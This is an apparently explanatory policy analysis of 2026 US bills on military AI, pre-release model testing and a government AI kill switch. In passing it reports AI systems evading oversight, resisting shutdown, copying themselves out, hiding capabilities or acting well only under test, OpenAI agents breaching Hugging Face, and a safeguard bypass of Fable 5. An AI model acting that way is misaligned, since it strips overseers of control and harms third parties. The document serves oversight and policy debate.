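The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that militaries must reserve some decisions for people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", because those decisions are too risky and consequential for machines. Even a machine that chose targets more accurately than any officer would not be allowed to start a nuclear war.

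The two views support the same rules while AI is unreliable, which is why Democrats could combine them in 2026. As AI becomes more reliable, they support different rules. The Coons–Reed view is somewhat convincing for ordinary weapons, since refusing a more accurate system could mean more civilian deaths. It is much less convincing for nuclear launch, because nobody can measure how reliably a system would decide whether to start a nuclear war with almost no evidence to test it on.

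### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10. Liang found that the AI sections in that version largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and took substantial portions from Kelly's. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, lists "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" among the provisions she worked to secure in the NDAA.

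The nuclear provision, which is the clearest, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If enacted, it would bind the Pentagon, unlike the 2024 policy statement. It does not include Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, so AI could still help choose targets. It would probably also allow AI in early warning, because a system that reports an attack does not decide how to respond.

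The provisions on other weapons are less strict than some coverage implied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as prohibiting lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee would thus write the directive's undefined phrase into law and allow autonomous weapons that meet that standard. Liang says the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

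The committee did make the phrase more specific. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and step in, allow a return to manual control, and keep records of how they chose their targets. After a strike, an investigator could use those records to find out whether anyone had exercised judgment. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against opponents who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have trouble carrying out these checks.

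Support from individual Republicans is harder to identify than support from the party. Democrats led the main bills behind the text, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base text, the draft that members then amend. Shortly before the markup, Slotkin said inclusion in the base text "means there's [bipartisan] agreement", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, sponsored the whole defense bill. Tom Cotton of Arkansas worked with Kelly on a separate provision about whether reliance on AI erodes soldiers' essential skills.

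The committee approved the $1.14 trillion defense bill 18 to 9, but the vote is weak evidence of how senators view its few sections on AI. Slotkin herself voted no because of the bill's cost and the war in Iran.

### The objection about speed

The military objection to human control is that a person is too slow, and Coons and Reed accept much of it. They warn in a summary of their bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), that China and Russia are bringing AI into their militaries at an accelerating pace, and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it doesn't match them. They add that speed must come with care, especially for lethal autonomous systems.

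If dozens of drones approach a ship at once, a sailor who has to approve every shot may not have time to do so before they arrive. Kelly's bill therefore does not prohibit autonomous weapons designed to intercept incoming threats, provided that their design includes human supervision. This exception seems sensible because these weapons fire at things that are already attacking, and a delay could kill the people they protect.

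Human approval is harder to require for attacks, because an enemy could protect its forces by jamming the signal between an unmanned weapon and its operator. Under Schiff's bill, a weapon that lost contact could not go on to select and engage targets that no authorized person had chosen. Supporters of human approval can reply that an operator may choose targets in advance. Schiff would let a person select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the weapon to track it and help time the shot, but would not let a person select every tank of a certain model, wherever the weapon found one.

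This answers much of the objection. However, mobile targets that appear after the signal is lost would escape, while a less careful opponent could hit such targets. Lawmakers who want human approval have to accept that disadvantage. They can reasonably argue that it is justified, because a weapon searching for new targets on its own is also the most likely to mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

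Speed is a weak reason to automate nuclear launch decisions. The United States keeps some of its warheads on submarines that are very hard to find, so it could retaliate even if a president took time to check a warning. Saving a few minutes would help little, and acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people.

### The final defense bill

The House defense bill is more cautious. It tells the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves most of the details to the department. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control. The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

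The Senate never passed its own version. On July 14 a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, as Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran. Staff from the House and Senate armed services committees still began working out a compromise in September.

In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that the main issues left to resolve included total spending, Iran and stock buybacks by defense contractors. It did not list AI weapons. That could mean the negotiators had settled the AI provisions, or that nobody considered them worth disputing. Negotiators could easily drop the Senate's stricter rules by adopting the House language, which would change little because Trump has already ordered a new directive.

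On December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune started the process for a Senate vote on a large package that might carry the NDAA along with government funding, which runs out on December 11. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the text might come out that weekend. Without a final text, it is not yet clear whether the nuclear ban or the rules on human judgment have survived.

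If Congress does not finish by January 3, both defense bills lapse. That would set these provisions back less than most, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and could put his own language into the next draft. The House and Trump would still have to accept it. Representative Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise this year.

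## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and federal testing before release

The Senate's defense bill would limit what the Pentagon does with AI, but private companies build most frontier models. On September 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would forbid developers to release the largest models unless they take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. The bill would not require a model to pass, which several early reports missed.

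### Who has to take part

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that regulators can observe computing power more easily than a model's abilities. But better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching increase in computing power, so some dangerous systems might fall below the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This requirement would keep a secretary from extending the rules to every developer without Congress's approval, but it would also slow changes to the threshold.

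A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. A small firm that heavily modifies another company's giant model would have the same duties as OpenAI. The definition also includes a developer that has only taken steps to start a training run, so some duties can begin long before a system is ready for release.

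### What developers hand over, and the penalty for refusing

Developers would have to give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs, and the Secretary would decide how much to ask for. Requests could cover the system's code, training data and weights, as well as detailed information about its design and training.

A developer that does not comply may not "deploy" its system, which means releasing it, selling it or giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing an open model. The fine is at least $1 million per day of violation, and it also applies to a developer that refuses to take part but releases nothing.

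Biometric Update wrote that the fine would hurt even the largest companies. The minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year, may not hurt them, because a company earning several billion dollars a year from a model could pay it and keep selling. However, the bill sets no maximum, and it doesn't specify who would choose the amount or how a developer could contest it.

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but the bill sets no separate start date for the ban on deployment. Read literally, the bill would require developers to join a program that did not yet exist, and it would give companies already selling covered models no grace period. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

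### What the testers would look for

The department would offer "standardized and classified" testing to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams would need skills comparable to sophisticated attackers' and would try to bypass a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Independent outsiders would also assess the models where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

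Adverse incidents include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary turns a system into a weapon. They also include "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do, and a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A red team can check whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, but it can't measure the model's effect on wages, which depends on what thousands of employers do with it after release.

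The bill lists seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario. An AI system may:

- behave contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviate from rules that its designers or operators set;
- change its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals that its designers or operators did not intend;
- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
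- otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity".

Only the last of these mentions harm. A customer-service chatbot that offers a refund against company policy has deviated from its rules, so it would meet the definition. A definition this broad causes few problems in a program that collects data, but it would be a poor trigger for a shutdown order.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. These are the ability to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments in pursuit of broad objectives, the ability to match or exceed human performance across most domains, and the potential to change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A system that only matches human abilities could therefore qualify, although many people reserve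 the term for AI that far exceeds them. The department would study how close tested models were to superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, but the bill does not ban it.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and suggest whether Congress should create a new agency or provide more money. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test models and write the plan.

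A separate clause calls for options in case superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) wrongly reported that the department could nationalize the technology if it judged certain risks probable enough. The department could propose nationalization, but the bill gives it no power to take over a company or a model. Critics can still object that a government study of nationalization might frighten investors.

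### Why the Energy Department

Neither senator explained why they chose the Department of Energy in their statements for *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). The most likely reason is that the department already does secret technical work on weapons. An earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (Senator Manchin's office), noted that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that its nuclear security agency has classified computing for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. A tester has to know which answers are correct to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, and secrecy laws keep that knowledge from most people at AI companies.

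Placing the program in the Energy Department has drawbacks. CAISI already tests the main developers' models, so a second program would duplicate some of its work. Weapons scientists have no obvious expertise in civil liberties or labor markets. The Energy Secretary also answers to the president, whereas an independent commission would have some protection from political pressure. Biometric Update expected both industry and civil-liberties advocates to question the choice of department.

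Another drawback is that the bill requires reports only to developers and to Congress, although Blumenthal said the program would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI and avoid many of its pitfalls. The bill also would not provide any new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. Unless Congress passed a separate appropriation, the department would have to take staff and computer time from its other work.

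### From a license to a testing program

Hawley and Blumenthal began with a much more ambitious plan, a framework for regulating AI that they published in September 2023, when they led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. It would have required companies to get a license to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

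An independent oversight body would have issued the licenses and audited companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, people harmed by AI could have sued, and the framework would have made clear that AI falls outside Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) noted that the framework also called for export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from adversary nations.

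S. 2938 does not require a license, set up an independent body or create a right to sue. It covers systems based only on the computing power used to train them, so it leaves out facial recognition and other risky uses of smaller models. Hawley put some of the missing provisions into other bills. The day after introducing S. 2938, he introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to let people sue over AI systems as defective products. He and Blumenthal also wrote the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companion chatbots away from children.

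Hawley called S. 2938 "pretty modest" in 2026 and said the country needed something to track the national security risks, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The powers it gives the government are modest, mostly testing models and writing reports. But companies would probably not consider the bill modest, because they could have to hand over their code, training data and weights.

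### The push for a vote

The bill got little attention in Congress until the summer of 2026. In mid-September, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

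They did not get their vote. The House was about to leave for recess, and Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By September 16, the Senate was also very unlikely to act before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked a different AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

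S. 2938 also faced an obstacle in the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wants federal law to displace state AI rules and was negotiating a rival AI bill. In early December 2026, S. 2938 was still in committee, unamended. It will lapse in January, though Democrats will then control the committee.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor of the bill on March 19, 2026, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk. That month she also released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which includes an Energy Department testing program with the same name as the bill's. An endorsement in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Senator Blackburn's office) noted that her draft would also make CAISI permanent, so the Energy and Commerce departments would both have a role. The Foundation for American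 Innovation, a think tank, attacked the whole draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), partly because the Energy Department would study nationalization.

In the House, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Like the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, it would make testing compulsory, but the two are not companion bills, which have the same text. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release the model only if they followed the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory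 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer said private testers could help but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

### Whether the bill amounts to licensing

Critics of S. 2938 describe it as a licensing scheme. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reported that developers would have to submit models for "testing and approval" and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) also reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria before release.

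The bill contains no such criteria and no approval step. A developer could still release a model that failed every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the program and supplied what the Secretary asked for. Hawley defended the program by saying, accurately, that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

Ball's criticism still has some merit, because the bill does not define what it means to participate and sets no deadline for the tests. A Secretary who disliked a model or its maker could keep asking for more material, and the developer would be out of compliance until it answered. The House bill is stricter about results but protects developers better against delay, because they could release a model if the NSA missed its deadline. A similar time limit would address much of Ball's criticism.

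Chemical Facility Security News made a more careful version of the objection. It accepted that the department would gain no direct regulatory authority, but called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into a real one. That could happen, since the 360-day plan must recommend licensing requirements. But Congress would have to vote on those requirements, and it would have test results to consider when it did.

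The government can also obstruct a model without such a law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority against Anthropic, which led to the suspension of access to one of its models. Senators complained in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" hurt American competitiveness and encouraged customers to choose Chinese open models. Developers who fear a federal veto may be better off with a narrow statute than with improvised orders. But S. 2938 would not replace those orders, because it doesn't limit the government's other powers.

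### The risk of theft

If the Energy Department held the weights of every frontier model, foreign intelligence services would try to steal them, and a single theft could let an adversary run all the models without their safeguards.

The bill's opening statement calls for a "secure testing and evaluation program", but the bill has no rules for protecting what developers submit. It doesn't limit who may copy a model's weights, restrict what outside assessors may take away or require the Department of Energy to delete anything after testing. The sponsors did not address theft in their statements announcing the bill. Their best reply would be that the department already guards nuclear weapons secrets and may well be better at security than some AI companies.

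That reply is only partly convincing, because a second copy of the model adds a risk of theft even if it is well guarded. Testers could often avoid the problem by working on the developer's premises, or by using the model remotely without receiving its weights. The bill allows this, since the Secretary may request weights but doesn't have to. A revised bill could make this the normal practice and allow transfers of weights only for tests that need them.

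### What testing can show

Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as saying that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough." One reason is that tests can miss rare failures. If testers run a model 1,000 times and see no dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model used a million times would fail about 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for an agent that works for days on an open-ended task.

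The problem is worse if a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave well only during the test. The bill's inclusion of scheming and its call for "blind" evaluations are clearly meant to address this. But Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

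This objection is much weaker against S. 2938 than against a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety, because the bill gives no certificate. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, even if they cannot prove that it is safe. If a red team got a model to write a working attack on a power company, officials would want to know before the model was released. Ho's remedy was to add reports of harmful incidents after release, so that the government could learn from failures its testers had missed. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

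Voluntary testing has the same scientific limits, and companies can also decline it. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Blumenthal said that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by their White House pledge, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The argument for requiring tests before release is that the government would then see even the least cooperative developer's models.

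### Whether release is too late

The hardest objection for the sponsors to answer is that the bill's ban would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the incident they used to promote it. The breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast noted, and S. 2938 does not count internal use as deployment.

MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, raised this problem eight months before the breach. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), it called the bill "a great first step" but faulted the sponsors for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

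The bill covers somewhat more than this criticism suggests. The duty to take part applies to developers whether or not they release anything, and the Secretary could request information about an unreleased model. But developers would not have to report that such a model existed, so officials would need to know about it already in order to ask. If they tested it and found that it could break out of its testing environment, they could only recommend precautions.

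Hawley and Blumenthal could fix part of this by requiring developers to notify the department before training a covered model, and to test the model before giving it access to tools or the internet. Developers would object that they change their models too often to wait for a federal tester each time. A reasonable compromise might let developers run the early tests themselves under federal rules, with the department stepping in when a model crossed a stated level of ability.

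## The AI Kill Switch Act and the power to shut systems down

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, for models that misbehave after thousands of businesses have started using them. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from attack. The bill's supporters overstate what several clauses do and understate what a few others do.

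### Which systems and companies it covers

An AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Those prices change, and if they halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether CISA should use prices from the time of training or later ones.

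The company must also offer the technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model that cost $300 million to train would be exempt if its owner earned only $400 million from it that year. The company need not have trained the model itself, so a software firm that earns enough from a product built on someone else's model could have the same duties as the developer, even if only the developer can shut the model down.

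Because coverage depends on the previous year's revenue, a company can be exempt just after it releases a model, when the model is least understood. For example, a startup with no AI revenue in 2027 could release its first frontier model in February 2028, earn $3 billion from it by December, and remain exempt until January 2029.

Established developers might claim a similar exemption for each new model, because the revenue has to come from "such technology", which could mean all of a company's covered systems or only the one at issue. A court might well reject the narrower reading, since it would defeat much of the bill, but the sponsors could clarify this by changing a few words.

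CISA could also close the gap, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The thresholds that newspapers reported in July might therefore change soon after the bill becomes law. Lieu and Moran's bill gives the agency much more freedom than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which Congress would have to approve a new definition. However, CISA could not remove the exemption for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

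### What a company must be able to do

CISA would have the same 90 days to write rules requiring four technical capabilities. A company would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Stopping inference would also halt the company's own agents, which would keep running if it only cut off customers' access. Suspending a single account would let the company block a criminal without interrupting a hospital's service.

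The Act requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that either the company or the Secretary identifies as likely to cause an incident or break the law. It doesn't state that a company must suspend an account whenever the Secretary names someone, but a company that received a list of names from the government might find it hard to refuse.

Throttling a system, meaning slowing it down, isn't one of the four capabilities the bill requires. CISA must consider it when writing the rules, along with other milder measures such as disabling a single ability or moving work to a backup system, but could decide to require none of them. It is therefore uncertain whether developers would have to be able to "throttle" a system or whether the bill would establish a graduated response, although the summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says both.

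If a company had built only an off switch, it might be unable to obey an order to slow down. That would be a serious loss, because in a doubtful case officials would be more willing to order a slowdown than a full shutdown.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not make companies submit systems for "mandatory testing before deployment", although 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with content from the advocacy group ControlAI, tells callers that it would. The bill doesn't even require companies to test the switch, and a shutdown procedure that nobody has practiced may fail when needed. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but they would be due 90 days after the binding rules.

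### The incidents that count

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
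- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. This definition is narrower than the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and would probably exclude a chatbot issuing an unauthorized refund.

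Lieu's office describes the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but only one kind of incident on the bill's list has a harm threshold. An agent that deleted a line from its activity log to hide a small mistake would count, because it concealed an action from monitoring. Requiring a report of that makes sense, since concealment may be the earliest warning of something worse. Using the same broad list to decide when the government may shut a system down is harder to justify.

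### An emergency order from start to finish

If a developer reported that one of its agents had obtained its own weights without permission, the Secretary, acting through CISA, would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The Secretary could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown.

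The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did). Without this rule, a company might overwrite the version involved in the incident before investigators could examine it. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance, for example by auditing the company or inspecting its premises. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that report.

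A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so a company that filed at the last minute might wait until a week after the order for a decision. If the Secretary didn't answer in time, the request would be considered refused. The company could also challenge the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order.

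It is reasonable for an order to take effect immediately, because a hearing could take longer than the emergency. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, and the order has no expiry date. Customers who depend on the system have no right to petition. The sponsors could make orders lapse after two weeks unless a court extended them, which would keep the speed and limit how long a mistaken order could last.

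An order also requires that something has already happened. If researchers showed that a widely used model could help anyone black out a city, the Secretary could not issue an order on that basis alone, but could act before anyone was hurt if a system hid its actions or resisted shutdown. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the clause about graduated measures that CISA must consider.

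### What defiance would cost

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that barely met the revenue test, the higher maximum would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the maximum fine.

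The Secretary could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as the company's good faith. The Secretary could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal court. This might worry a large company more than a fine, because a judge could order it to comply, and executives who ignored the order would risk being held in contempt.

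The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form. Read literally, though, the provision might also excuse a company whose kill switch broke during an emergency, if the company repaired it in that time.

### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind July's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That is doubtful, because the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach happened "during an internal evaluation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

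The best argument that the bill applies to the incident comes from its definition of red-teaming, which requires a "controlled environment". Once the agents had escaped and entered another company's systems, OpenAI no longer controlled the environment, so the red-teaming had arguably ended. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments, so OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. The wording seems to favor OpenAI, though a court might be reluctant to treat a real attack as part of a test.

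PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported that OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. On Broadband Breakfast's reading, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude the pre-release model. One could argue that OpenAI qualifies because of its other products, and that the definition of covered technology depends only on computing costs. The testing exception would apply to both models either way.

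Even if the bill had applied, it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI identified its agents only after the attack. OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. An order could still have required OpenAI to keep the models and their records for investigators.

The exception for testing makes sense because red teams deliberately provoke bad behavior. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute noted in his endorsement that advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers in controlled tests. If every such result counted as an incident, a developer could face a shutdown order for finding a problem, and some developers would test less thoroughly.

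The sponsors could protect honest testing and still cover a breach like July's. They could say that the exception no longer applies once a system acts on computers whose owners haven't agreed to take part, and that the bill also covers models used only inside a company.

### The June suspension of Anthropic's models

The sponsors' other example is the government's action against Anthropic. The company had recently launched Fable 5 for general use. Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

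Commerce used export law, which covers technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The National Law Review called this the first known use of such a letter, or of any export control, on a particular frontier model.

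The directive still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka attributed the full shutdown to Anthropic's privacy practices, since the company did not collect the information needed for a narrower cutoff. Commerce lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored access.

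Officials were apparently worried about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It also said that the method had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence.

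In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the case for what the government did, which is that officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. A quick suspension can be undone, but a foreign government that has used a model to find a way into a power grid will keep what it learned.

Lieu's office nevertheless says that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". The law was awkward because it restricts who may have access to a model, while the concern was what this model could do for any user. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have legally kept using Fable 5.

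It was also unclear whether the export rules authorized the order. Lawfare described the order's legal basis as at least superficially plausible. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the letter targeted the models themselves, although users receive only a model's outputs, and that the possibility of future access may not count as a release under the rules.

H.R. 9917 would give the government a clearer shutdown power, but officials probably could not have used it in June. Their worry then was that a person could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Such a trick does not make the model resist a shutdown or hide from a monitor, and it does not by itself show that the model is pursuing its own goal. Anthropic also said it knew of no harmful result. Officials with the same worry would therefore probably have to use export law again, which the bill leaves intact.

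Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Court review and reports to Congress, which the bill requires, would help make the process fair and transparent. But the bill would set no technical standard for an unsafe deployment, and the Secretary could still order a shutdown without telling the company why.

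### Political misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a government kill switch over any information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also raised First Amendment concerns. In 2010, lawmakers considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies but dropped it, partly because of the risk to free speech.

This objection is strong because many people now use AI systems to learn about politics. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers could press the Secretary to look for a covered incident, and the clause on concealment might allow the Secretary to find one even if the public had not been harmed. The two officials the Secretary must consult also work for the president. The bill offers some protection, since an order has to be proportionate and a company can challenge it in court.

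Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsors the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to build a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

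Kennedy's approach removes the danger that an official will misuse the switch, but it relies on a company that may lose millions of dollars each day its system is off and might doubt that anything is wrong. A federal order would be most useful when the company can stop its system but won't. Congress could let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge's approval within a few days.

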